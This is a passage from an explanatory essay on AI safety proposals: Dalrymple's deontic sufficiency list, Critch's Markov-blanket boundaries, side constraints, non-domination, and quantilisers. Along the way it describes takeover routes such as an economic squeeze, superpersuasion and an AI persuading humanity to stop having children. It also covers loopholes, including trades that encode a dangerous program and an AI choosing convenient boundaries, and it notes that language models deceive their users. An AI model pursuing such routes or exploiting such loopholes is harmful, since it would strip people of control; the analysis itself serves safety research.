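| Economic squeeze | AI systems acquire nearly all means of production through individually innocent deals | All of it, if living standards hold up |
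| Superpersuasion | AI systems produce messages that reliably make people adopt the systems' goals | All of it |
| Security dilemma | Militaries run by AI strike first and escalate, because attack is easier than defence and nobody can make a credible promise | Very little |

The list does well against violence. It does badly against the economic squeeze, in which people may be healthy and well fed but no longer decide what anyone does with the world's resources. Dalrymple noted that AI systems might be especially likely to squeeze people out in this way if developers had successfully trained them not to use force. A ban on violence could therefore make this threat worse. (The security dilemma has a similar twist. If people can always correct a military AI, which is usually a safety feature, its promises to other AIs aren't worth much.)

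Superpersuasion is even harder. It could happen without a single scheming AI if many AI systems together shaped a new human culture around an ideology no human would have invented. People in that culture might say they were perfectly happy with it.

Dalrymple knows that the list needs more than physical safety. In 2024 he said he wanted to formalise rules against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation. A rule about autonomy could cover superpersuasion and bloodless takeovers, and a rule about exclusion could cover the economic squeeze, but nobody knows how to write these two rules. For exclusion, Dalrymple suggested having the AI treat humans as players in a cooperative game, even if it can predict them so well that it would more naturally treat them as part of the environment, though he said he hadn't thought much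 about it. A rule about autonomy would have to separate persuasion from manipulation, and D'Alessandro doubts that there is a principled line, since a superhumanly persuasive AI could presumably convince people without deceiving them.

The hypothesis is therefore fairly plausible for catastrophes that involve killing people, but it remains only a hope for those in which people hand over the future peacefully.

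### Harm done and harm allowed

The sample list can restrict only the AI's own actions, or it can cover outcomes no matter who causes them. The household robot can obey a rule never to poison anyone if it just stands in a corner. To make sure that nobody else poisons anyone either, it has to inspect the guests' bags and perhaps restrain a guest who has brought arsenic.

A rule about the AI's own conduct is easy to meet, because an AI that is switched off meets it. But such a rule can't end the acute risk period, since all five threats could come from somebody else's AI. A rule about outcomes, whoever causes them, can end that period, but it requires the AI to police everyone.

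Dalrymple accepted this. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a compilation he endorsed as a fine picture of his best hope at the time, includes his tweets about a night-watchman AI. Its citizens might include AIs as well as humans, and everyone could have their own AI because the night-watchman would stop them going to war. He thought it would need to be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend people's boundaries, including those of aggressors. He also acknowledged that a single failure of the night-watchman could be the end for everyone.

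He gave it a utility function too. For each citizen i, let bᵢ be zero if nobody has violated their boundaries and negative otherwise, and let rᵢ be zero if they have their basic share of natural resources and negative otherwise. The night-watchman's score is the lowest of all these numbers:

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

Taking the minimum stops the AI from sacrificing one person for the comfort of the rest. But if a murder counts as −100, the score is −100 whether one person is murdered or everyone is. After the first murder, the score gives the AI no reason to prevent the others. Adding up the violations would fix this, but then the AI might kill one person to prevent two murders. The formula is only a sketch from a tweet, and Dalrymple may no longer defend it. In the January 2026 conversation with Vals, he discussed his rejection of optimising the world for any single-dimensional measure, calling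 such optimisation "essentially, the root of all evil".

A new AI could not bring such a score near zero, because people would go on attacking each other while it was getting started. In a footnote to the hypothesis, Dalrymple therefore suggests that for a fixed initial period, while the AI builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", the features would count only the difference its own actions make. Suppose there would be 1,000 murders in a week without the AI. During the initial period, it would score −2 if there were 1,002 murders and 0 if there were still 1,000. After that period, a week with 1,000 murders would score −1,000.

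This makes the hypothesis more feasible, but it is least strict when the AI is gaining most of its power. The footnote leaves open whether an AI that prevents 100 murders may kill 50 people in the process. The comparison is also with a dangerous world, so a plan that replaces one 20 per cent chance of catastrophe with another doesn't change the total and could score 0.

### Could an AI do its duty and still be dangerous?

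A list of prohibitions resembles *deontology*, the family of moral theories in which duties don't depend mainly on which act has the best results. D'Alessandro argues that deontology isn't safe to teach an AI, even though it is popular with philosophers and the public and most versions have strong principles against harm. He worries that an AI that consistently follows such principles could come to favour extinction. He agrees with Dalrymple that safety is separate from morality, and thinks safety should come first when the possible harm is extreme, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction.

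The argument starts from a common view that reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons for providing a similar benefit. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, though perhaps not to save a million. Parents help to cause both the pain and the pleasure their child will experience, so on this view having a child is wrong unless the pleasure is dramatically greater than the pain. The philosopher David Benatar, who reaches the same conclusion by a slightly different route, accepts that it would be better if humanity died out.

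The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have described an even stranger consequence, as a challenge to deontologists rather than as advice. A drive to the shops delays other drivers, which slightly changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children exist. The driver has helped cause everything bad that happens to those children and their descendants. If he stays at home, other children will suffer instead, but he will only have allowed it. So it seems he should stay at home, and do as little as possible for the rest of his life.

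An AI that accepted all this might simply switch itself off, but D'Alessandro describes worse possibilities. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. By its own principles, it would then be committing an enormous wrong. It could find it easy to justify painlessly disabling about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more later. An AI more reluctant to use force could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

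Other versions of deontology have similar problems. If nobody may impose serious harm without consent, having children is wrong, because unborn people can't consent to being born. An AI following this rule might dismiss everyone who disagrees as unreasonable. Some philosophers deny that a million deaths are worse than one, and a few of them would choose which group to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people in each. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, that lottery would give extinction a one in three chance. Theories based on self-ownership and non-interference, the closest to Dalrymple's boundaries, may avoid some of these problems, but they make it hard to justify stopping a hobbyist from engineering a deadly virus in his garage.

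These cases are good reasons not to give an AI a general principle about harm and let it work out the consequences. They are weaker against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because developers would choose the list for safety and could put humanity's survival on it. D'Alessandro says that some moral rules would probably be safe. But the sample list does not rule out his persuasion case. An AI could talk everyone out of having children, and so end humanity in little more than a century, without violating anything on the list, because nobody would die early, suffer an injury or go without clean water.

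Developers could add a rule about births, but then somebody will think of another case. A more general objection is that no finite list of duties can be enough. Without attacking anyone, an AI could take over farming, power and medicine, wait until nobody else knew how to run them, and then stop. This example works against a list that covers only the AI's own conduct. A list that covers everything that happens would rule it out by including a guaranteed standard of living.

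The general objection would also rule out lists that work. No finite list captures all of ethics, but a finite list can be enough for a narrow purpose if it forbids a lot. For example, an AI that follows the single rule "do nothing" won't attack anyone. The hard part is finding a list that is enough for safety and still lets the AI do what it takes to end the acute risk period, and nobody has yet found one.

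### How long would the list have to hold?

Dalrymple called his plan a stop-gap, and expected that humanity would eventually need something more like full value alignment to avoid wasting most of its potential. Kolly and Segerie report that he was optimistic about finding a list that ensures safety "for a few weeks", until someone discovers a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI would have so much influence during that time.

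But Dalrymple himself suggested that the founding coalition might limit the AI's top-level policy to "some number of decades", depending on how long it would take to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. The risk of a catastrophe that the list doesn't cover is much greater over decades than over weeks. Suppose the chance of one is one in a thousand each week. If that chance stays the same, the total risk is 0.4 per cent over four weeks and 79 per cent over 30 years.

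Regular revision could bring the weekly chance down. Kolly and Segerie describe a version in which the top-level policy runs for perhaps a week at a time, after which people can restart everything if they don't like the results. This should work well against the economic squeeze, which is slow and, at least at first, leaves people able to see what is happening. It should also let people fix rules that turn out to be too strict, such as a ban on surgery. It works badly against superpersuasion, because people whom an AI has persuaded won't want to change the list, and not at all against anything that kills everyone within the week. A time limit therefore makes the hypothesis considerably more plausible, provided the list is already good enough to keep people alive and able to think for themselves.

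Dalrymple has recently become more optimistic about language models. In *Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, a critic of his newer views, he said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models had grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thought this made full alignment much easier than he had expected. If he is right, there is less need to separate safety from everything else people value, because an AI could learn all of it together. Alfour replied that neither humans nor language models have found any such abstraction, and that if they had, they should be able to settle questions such as abortion rights. Dalrymple offered an answer on abortion, which Alfour disputed. Both agreed that language models still deceive their users, and Dalrymple would not trust them in critical systems unless they had to use tools for formal verification.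 Formal verification means proving mathematically that something meets a written specification, so somebody would still have to write one.

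## Can boundaries around people be turned into a precise constraint?

Proving that an AI's plan obeys "don't harm people" requires expressing that phrase mathematically. The most developed attempt starts from *boundaries*, the interfaces between living things and their surroundings, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin and senses. Talking to someone affects them through their boundary, while shooting them breaks it. If that difference can be defined precisely, an AI could respect it without a theory of what people value. This is why Dalrymple based much of his deontic sufficiency hypothesis on boundaries.

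### Critch's definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, starts with the whole world. Time moves in steps, each step has a complete state with no detail left out, and the next state depends only on the present one. He then divides each state into four parts:

- **V**, the *viscera*, is the inside of the living thing. For a person, this is roughly the brain and organs.
- **A**, the *active boundary*, is whatever the inside mostly controls, such as speech and the movement of hands.
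- **P**, the *passive boundary*, is whatever the surroundings mostly control, such as the light falling on the retina.
- **E**, the *environment*, is everything else.

From one step to the next, the environment (E) may affect the passive boundary (P), P may affect the viscera (V), V may affect the active boundary (A), and A may affect E. But E must not directly affect V or A, and V must not directly affect P or E. If these restrictions hold, A and P form a *Markov blanket* around V, which means that for someone who already knows V, A and P, also knowing E doesn't help predict what V and A will do next.

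Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. The *mutual information* between two things is the number of bits that learning one of them tells you, on average, about the other. Write V′ for the state of the viscera one step later, and likewise for the other parts. Then

Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The vertical bar means "given that you already know". Infiltration is influence that reaches a person without passing through her senses. Exfiltration is information that leaves her without passing through her actions, as when somebody reads her mind. Critch combines the values from each step into one figure, for example by averaging them or taking the largest.

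A living thing also has to make decisions. A *decision rule*, in Critch's sense, takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. E is not an input, so the rule can describe the living thing perfectly only if there is no infiltration. The decisions must also keep this description roughly true, which means the living thing keeps itself going. It doesn't have to decide well, and Critch thinks many organisms look for what is good enough rather than what is best. The environment has a matching rule, and must stay hospitable enough for the living thing to survive.

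Scott Garrabrant doubted that the boundary described in the post really splits into an active and a passive part. Both people control a handshake, for instance. Critch responded by proposing to use a method from game theory for dividing credit to calculate how much the inside and the outside each contribute to every feature, and then to assign the feature to whichever contributes more.

### Rain on the window

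Suppose a woman sits in a room with an open window. Each minute, it is equally likely to be raining or dry outside, whatever the weather was the minute before. She wants the window shut when it rains. The sound of the rain takes one minute to reach her ears and another to reach her mind.

The rain completely determines what she wants, yet infiltration is zero because, at every step, her ears already contain everything that is about to affect her mind. Looking outside would not help predict her next thought.

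Now suppose somebody has put an implant in her brain, connected to a rain gauge, that makes her want the window shut whenever it rains. Her wishes match the weather as closely as before, but the influence no longer passes through her ears. Someone who knew everything about her mind and senses would still have only a 50% chance of predicting her next wish, which the weather determines, so infiltration is 1 bit a minute. If the implant works in only one minute out of ten, at random, and she listens for herself the rest of the time, infiltration falls to about 0.05 bits a minute.

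So far the measure does what Critch wants. But suppose the implant jams, so that she wants the window shut all the time. The implant still controls her wishes, but infiltration is now zero, because mutual information measures how two things vary together, and neither the implant's signal nor her wishes vary. An AI that controlled everyone in the same way all the time would therefore pass the test.

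Bits are also a poor measure of harm. If a sniper has a one in a million chance of firing in a given minute, his decision carries at most about 0.00002 bits, even if the shot is certain to kill. The implant that makes her get up and shut a window carries 50,000 times as much.

The obvious way to handle the jammed implant is to ask what the woman would want if somebody switched it off. Critch may well have intended this causal question, since he draws his boundaries as causal diagrams. But his formulas use only a probability distribution over histories of the world. They would detect the implant if the distribution included some histories in which it was off. Somebody would then have to choose which histories to include and how likely to make them, and the amount of infiltration would depend on those choices.

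### What researchers want from boundaries

Critch wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. Different observers can measure the same flow of information, whereas preferences are particular to each individual, so he suspects that colonies of very different living things tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. He called this speculation, but added, "I think there's a theorem here." His model for how AI should treat people is the Belmont Report, the US ethics statement on human-subjects research, because science is already a powerful non-human institution that has to respect people's autonomy.

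This leads to *boundary protocols*, the idea that finding and following the right protocol would make all cooperation with other agents safe. Chris Lakin, a researcher who has collected and explained much of this work, describes it in roughly these terms in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. Dalrymple replied that this would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but that he couldn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

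Dalrymple aims to formalise the three prohibitions he described in 2024, against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and excluding them from cooperation. He borrowed this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Infiltration is a natural candidate for measuring harm and perhaps disrespect for autonomy. It does not obviously measure exclusion, because a company that refuses to deal with someone is not influencing them in a way that bypasses their senses.

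Garrabrant is less concerned with morality and, in Lakin's summary, cares about boundaries because they keep causes local and the world predictable. His *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes dividing a world into objects, such as groups of atoms, from dividing it into features. He prefers to keep the word "boundary" for objects. Critch replied that he wanted it to cover social boundaries too, which he thinks are often Markov blankets in a more abstract space. The definition matters for safety because a purely physical boundary could protect people against assault but not fraud.

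Lakin prefers the word *membrane* because a boundary, in everyday speech, is often something a person announces, such as "don't phone me after nine", while a membrane exists whether or not anyone mentions it. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin (2023) defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket and treats exfiltration as a matter of privacy. His main hypothesis is that most, perhaps all, active harm from AI forcibly breaks a more or less objective separation between people and their surroundings. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* applies the same idea to bacteria, which keep their insides intact, and to nations, which defend their borders.

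### Consent

Critch illustrates consent with two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. A great deal crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, as long as Bailey's decision rule opens the membrane and keeps operating.

Surgery works in a similar way. The surgeon may cut because the patient's own decision rule lets the surgeon in. However, a patient under general anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. She gave permission at an earlier step, and Critch's formulas, which only relate one step to the next, can't represent a permission that lasts or its limits, such as agreeing to the removal of one kidney and not the other. A boundary protocol would have to record promises. A reply under Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) tentatively suggests treating a promise as handing over a piece of oneself, so that breaking it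 becomes a kind of theft.

Persuasion is harder to rule out. Speech enters through the ears, so infiltration is zero whether the speaker is a friend giving advice or an AI that has worked out which sentence will make the listener sign over her house. The test for consent doesn't help, because she signs according to her own decision rule. A commenter on Lakin's 2023 post objected that restricting an attacker to the expected channel is little comfort, and that the only responsible course for a person surrounded by an unfriendly superintelligence might be to take in no information at all for a very long time. Lakin agreed that this was a problem and hoped that a later proposal would solve it. The gap is serious in a definition meant to prevent catastrophes, because superpersuasion is one of Dalrymple's five routes to catastrophe.

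Brain scans expose a worse problem with the formula. Scanning a woman's brain takes information out of her without any action on her part, so it counts as exfiltration. But once the environment contains a copy that stays accurate, V adds nothing to what is already in E, and exfiltration drops to zero. The formula would count the scan but nothing done with the copy afterwards, including testing a million arguments on it to find one that works. Lakin accepts that boundaries fail here. In his view, other people are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their insides. Dalrymple proposes that an AI should treat people as players in a game even when it has that information, which adds a moral rule that doesn't follow from the flow of information.

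### Poison, birth and borders

Under Critch's definition, boundaries don't cover cancer, as Dalrymple expected, because a tumour is part of the viscera and can grow without any infiltration. The constraint allows an AI to help a surgeon remove the tumour if the patient agrees, but gives it no reason to offer that help.

Critch's measure of leakage can't distinguish the carbon dioxide that everybody breathes out from nerve gas. Both reach other people's blood through their lungs, so both infiltrate if the lining of the lungs belongs to the viscera, and neither does if it belongs to the passive boundary. The important difference is that someone who breathes a little carbon dioxide goes on living and making decisions, while someone who breathes nerve gas does not. Critch's requirement that the environment stay hospitable captures this difference.

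To handle small doses of toxin, the constraint needs a threshold for how much an outside influence may change a person's decision rule or shorten her life. Alcohol changes the rule within an hour, and a trace of lead changes it slightly over many years. The mathematics doesn't determine the right threshold. A threshold applied to each polluter separately would permit a thousand doses that are harmless individually but fatal together, so the AI would have to limit the total.

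Another commenter asked Critch how boundaries form and disappear. A baby grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, and a dying person may lose them over years. A graded measure can track such changes. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025), for example, gives each point in space a number from 0 to 1 for how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. But a sharper boundary doesn't make a thing matter more. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a fairly clear boundary, which usually lasts much longer than a living thing's. A fetus may have a blanket of its own, but so does each of its cells, and all of them lie inside the mother's. Somebody has to decide which blankets an AI should protect, and neither side of the abortion debate will accept a measurement in bits as the answer.

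Two parts of Critch's account conflict in the case of euthanasia. A patient who asks a doctor to end her life decides to open her own boundary, just as Bailey does. But under Critch's definition, a living system also makes decisions that keep it going, so an AI that protected people's ability to go on deciding would stop the doctor. Because the definition describes what living things usually do, it can't settle what a person may choose.

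The boundaries of property and nations depend on convention. Critch counts a fence around a family's yard and a national border among his examples, although he says he doesn't mean any social norm whatsoever. If the neighbours had put the fence two metres to the left, it would separate the families just as well. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2024 conversation thought this flexibility could be useful, because an AI could enforce the boundaries that local law already protects. That is sensible for garden fences but helps less where two countries claim the same province, since the AI would have to take a side. It also makes the constraint only as good as the law.

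### The clock

Dalrymple called the single clock in the current formalism "clearly inadequate". The length of its steps alone can change what counts as a violation.

Suppose each step lasts an hour. A neighbour can leave home, knock on the woman's door and persuade her to come for a walk within one step. Neither her mind nor her senses contained any trace of this at the start of the hour, so an ordinary visit counts as infiltration. If each step instead lasts a trillionth of a second, light needs about seven steps to cross two millimetres of skin, so nothing can get from the air to her brain without being in her skin first. If that skin belongs to the passive boundary, P, a bullet reaches her brain through P, just as a sound does, and infiltration is zero.

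The resolution of the time steps is crucial for a rule against harming a living thing, though Critch may be right that it isn't crucial for his purpose, which was to define one. Dalrymple would replace the clock with a *partial order*, a record of which events could have influenced which others, with no common time. This avoids picking one step length for the whole world, though somebody still has to decide how finely to divide events. Garrabrant wants to define boundaries without assuming time at all. Dalrymple thinks that would be better still and might turn out to be necessary, but is even harder.

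*Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (Topos Institute, 2024), written by a participant after an April 2024 workshop on boundaries, proposes double categorical systems theory as a better language for the problem. The theory is a general mathematics of how systems fit together into larger ones. It could make the problem easier to state clearly, but would not by itself determine which influences to forbid.

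### Who finds the boundaries?

An AI can't apply even a perfect definition of a boundary if it can't tell where people are. It receives data such as pixels, prices and temperatures, and has to work out which of these relate to which person.

People also move, and Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that this ruled out the whole approach. If a model divides the world into small regions of space and time, and a grasshopper might hop left or right, no fixed set of regions surrounds it in both cases. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once you know it, not just a fixed set of regions. Demski then qualified his claim to allow for these more general blankets.

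*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that follows things as they move. It labels every observed element as object, boundary or environment, updates the labels over time, and looks for the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the boundary usually travelled with the flame, although in some runs the algorithm labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object. The algorithm largely answers the worry about grasshoppers.

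Beck and Ramstead's test on Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, is less encouraging for AI safety. In the algorithm's most common solution, the swinging balls were the object and the resting balls were its environment. In the next most common, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both are reasonable. Beck and Ramstead say that a system can have exponentially many blankets and that information theory alone isn't enough to choose among them, so they add a preference for simple descriptions. But the simplest description of a city may well consist of households, firms and traffic, with no individual people. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, stresses that it works without any guidance about what the blanket it finds should mean or do.

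The algorithm also assumes that everything changes linearly, so Beck and Ramstead warn against relying on it for prediction. But an AI that has to check its plans before acting needs to predict where people's boundaries will be.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find agents in unlabelled data from a small simulated world. His program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. The program soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated agents that behaved identically as one agent.

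These mistakes would be dangerous in a safety constraint. A married couple share resources and interact all day. If an AI took them for one agent, it would treat a husband's violence against his wife as internal to that agent, the way cancer is internal to a person. Gunnar Zarncke says that his method can't yet find agents in real-world data, and that it fails without enough detail about their insides, which nobody can observe in humans.

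Better instruments will not remove that last difficulty, because an AI needs to know V to calculate whether anything has infiltrated a person, and reading V directly is exfiltration. An AI that checked everyone's boundaries in full would have to read everyone's mind. It could estimate V from the outside, but the estimate would be least reliable in the cases that matter most, such as telling whether a person changed her own mind or an intruder changed it.

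Letting an AI find the boundaries that are supposed to restrain it also creates a conflict of interest. If a system can be partitioned in two equally good ways, an AI under pressure to finish a task has a reason to prefer the one that makes the task easier. Dalrymple's main plan is for people to help build the AI's world model, including its list of what exists. That seems much safer, but people would then draw the boundaries, which gives up some of the hope that the boundaries are already there to be found.

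### Counting violations or refusing to commit them

Even an AI that could find everyone's boundaries and measure every violation would need a rule for combining the measurements. If it averages infiltration over 30 years of one-minute steps, a minute of total control over someone's mind is divided by nearly 16 million. If it takes the maximum, then after one bad minute it has no reason to prevent others just as bad. If it adds the violations up, it may commit one violation to prevent two others.

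The philosopher Robert Nozick dealt with this last problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whose "night-watchman state" is the precursor of Dalrymple's night-watchman AI. He described a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total number of rights violations and so permit violating one person's rights to stop others from violating more. He preferred *side constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of preventing violations. An AI under such a constraint could choose any plan in which its own actions never push anyone's infiltration above some small limit.

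Side constraints suit a machine that people don't fully trust, because they forbid murder whatever the machine calculates about the greater good. Their weakness is that a violation is sometimes the only way to prevent something far worse. In the discussion under Lakin's compilation, a critic gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940. Someone replying wonders whether the theory needs to minimise net violations after all, but worries that this comes very close to utilitarianism. Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", which is the kind of case that existential safety is about.

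Since no workable rule can forbid every tiny chance of harm, he argued that a community may prohibit an activity that is too risky if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. An AI could then stop a hobbyist from engineering a virus before he had violated anyone's boundary, and compensate him for the loss. It would still need to know how much risk justifies a ban.

### Power that stays unused

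All the measures so far cover what an AI does or what happens while it is running. An AI that could read or rewrite anyone's mind, but never does, would have zero infiltration and exfiltration and would obey every side constraint.

Philosophers in the *republican* tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that people living under a powerful AI are unfree even if it never interferes with them. They define freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has arbitrary power over you. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this tradition to AI and argues that the power to interfere makes people unfree, whether or not anyone uses it. Conversely, some interference leaves people free. For example, keeping drink away from an alcoholic may protect his ability to choose sobriety.

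*The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about people's ability to override an AI, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who distinguishes people who escape interference by luck, perhaps because those in power are fond of them, from people who are well protected against it. Critch's formulas don't capture this difference, because they measure influence in the histories that are likely to happen. A test for domination would have to measure the most infiltration the AI could cause with any policy open to it. An AI strong enough to protect everyone from armed attack could cause an enormous amount.

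This matters for existential safety even if one doesn't share the republicans' view of freedom. People who are safe only because an AI is well disposed towards them can lose everything through one fault or bad update. The republican remedy is Pettit's "antipower", people's ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs them. For an AI, that could be a human veto. *The Veto Variable* notes that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary power over the AI, and so objectionable if an AI is the kind of being that domination can wrong. In any case, antipower depends on what people can do to the AI, so no constraint on the AI's own conduct can supply it.

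## How can an AI pursue a goal without maximising it?

An AI can also be safer because it pursues its goal less hard, so that mistakes in the goal do less damage. Suppose a school asks an AI to raise money, and the AI's score is the amount it raises. It has five plans to choose from, and knows how often people raising money for a school choose each one:

| Plan | How often people choose it | Expected takings |
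|---|---|---|
| Bake sale | 50 per cent | $500 |
| Raffle | 40 per cent | $1,000 |
| Sponsored run | 9 per cent | $3,000 |
| Letters to rich former pupils | Just under 1 per cent | $20,000 |
| Blackmailing a rich former pupil | 1 in 10 million | $1,000,000 |

A maximiser blackmails someone, because the score doesn't mention the law.

### Good enough

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* to mean searching through options until you find one that meets a set standard. If the school asks for at least $2,000, the run, the letters and the blackmail all qualify, and an AI that considers blackmail first will choose it. An AI that maximises its chance of raising $2,000 is even more dangerous, because rain could ruin the run, while aiming for a million dollars leaves a wide margin for error.

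A satisficer could also build another AI and tell it to raise as much money as possible. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges the objection that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice.

### Quantilisers

The MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions. Its designers choose a fraction q and a *base distribution* γ, which gives each action a a probability γ(a), such as the probability that a person would take it. The agent then:

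1. ranks the actions by expected utility;
2. goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of q;
3. picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 0.1, the AI chooses from the top tenth, which consists of the run, the letters and the blackmail. It organises a run nine times out of ten and nearly always writes letters otherwise. With q = 0.01, it nearly always writes letters. With q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

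No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative, and P(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks a, then

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and so Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the chance of blackmail rises from one in ten million to at most one in 100,000. Designers don't have to know what c is, because the bound holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. This makes it useful when they can't write down everything people value. Quantilising also achieves the highest expected score of any rule that obeys the bound for every possible harm. Such a rule has to keep each action's probability to at most γ(a)/q, and it scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions as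 much probability as they are allowed, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to one.

Quantilisers have some protection against building a maximiser. If people almost never respond to a request for school funds by building a ruthless AI, a quantiliser that imitates them will almost never do it either. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. The amount of protection probably depends on the job. AI engineers routinely train programs to maximise scores, so a quantiliser that imitated them would do so too.

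### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with the number of choices. If an AI makes 1,000 choices a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within 100 days is 63 per cent. For people making the same number of choices at the base rate of disaster, the chance would be 1 per cent.

That is the mild case, where each choice is dangerous or safe by itself, but harm can also come from a combination of choices. If q is 1/8 and the AI makes two choices, each harmful choice is at most 8 times as likely as normal, but a harmful pair can be 64 times as likely. Over n choices, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

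Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and people would choose either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5, no single trade is more than twice as likely as it would be if people were trading. But together the trades can encode any program of a million bits, including a dangerous AI, and that sequence can be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as it would be if people were trading.

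The AI could instead quantilise over complete plans, choosing once from the top 1 per cent of million-minute trading records. The expected harm from the whole plan is then at most 100 times an ordinary trader's, but the AI does only about as well as the best of 100 ordinary traders, however many decisions the plan involves.

Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes an intermediate approach, assuming that the unknown harm is the sum of separate harms from each step. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case, so quantilising a long series of choices isn't fundamentally harder than maximising over it. The assumption is reasonable for a fundraiser who might offend one donor at a time, but false for the trading program, where no single trade does any harm.

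### Where would a safe base distribution come from?

A limit of one hundred times the risk under γ is useful only if that risk is small, so the guarantee depends on the choice of γ. A uniform distribution over actions is easy to write down but nearly useless, because it makes robbing a bank as likely as asking for a loan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses power-seeking in decision rules that include quantilisers with a uniform base distribution.

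The natural alternative is to learn γ from people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing, then asking it to continue a text in which a good person describes how they will do the task. The quantiliser takes many such descriptions and picks one of the best. But some of these "good people" will only think they are good. Worse, the model may write a few of the descriptions by imitating a deceptive AI posing as a helpful human, which could produce an impressive plan. These rare characters may occupy more of the top fraction as q gets smaller.

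*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilising adds little to the underlying language model, because a quantiliser becomes more dangerous as fast as it becomes more capable. Quantilising also takes a lot of compute, since finding a one-in-a-million plan requires about a million samples. A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from. That seems right, and it makes the model's safety much more important than the choice of q.

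Better prediction doesn't necessarily help. If a model can predict almost exactly what a person would do, γ puts nearly all its probability on one action, which leaves the quantiliser little to choose from. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers also do badly when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In that case γ is already risky, and its good and bad effects might cancel out for people but not for a quantiliser.

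Nobody knows the right value of q. *Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A company competing for customers would be tempted to keep turning the knob for better performance.

### Aiming for a target

A quantiliser still ranks actions with higher expected utility above those with lower. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators in the SatisfIA project want to avoid this by giving an AI an *aspiration*, a target value or range to meet, with no reward for exceeding it. In the simplest version, the AI has to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number.

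Giving an AI a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise isn't safe by itself. An AI told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could toss a coin to choose between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the coin weighted so that the expected temperature is exactly right. SatisfIA's algorithm tries to avoid this by passing a moderate target from each step to the next.

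Suppose a household robot has to bring home three oranges on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy one bag of four oranges or two bags. From its world model, the robot works out the lowest and highest number of oranges it could expect after each choice:

- Staying at home gives 0.
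- Walking gives between 4 and 8.
- Taking the bus gives between 2 and 4.

Three is within the range for the bus, so the robot can take the bus and keep its target. If it arrives in time, it has to raise the target to make up for the half of cases in which it gets nothing. Three was halfway between 2 and 4, so the new target is halfway between 4 and 8, which is 6. The robot tosses a coin and buys one bag or two. On average it brings home ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 oranges.

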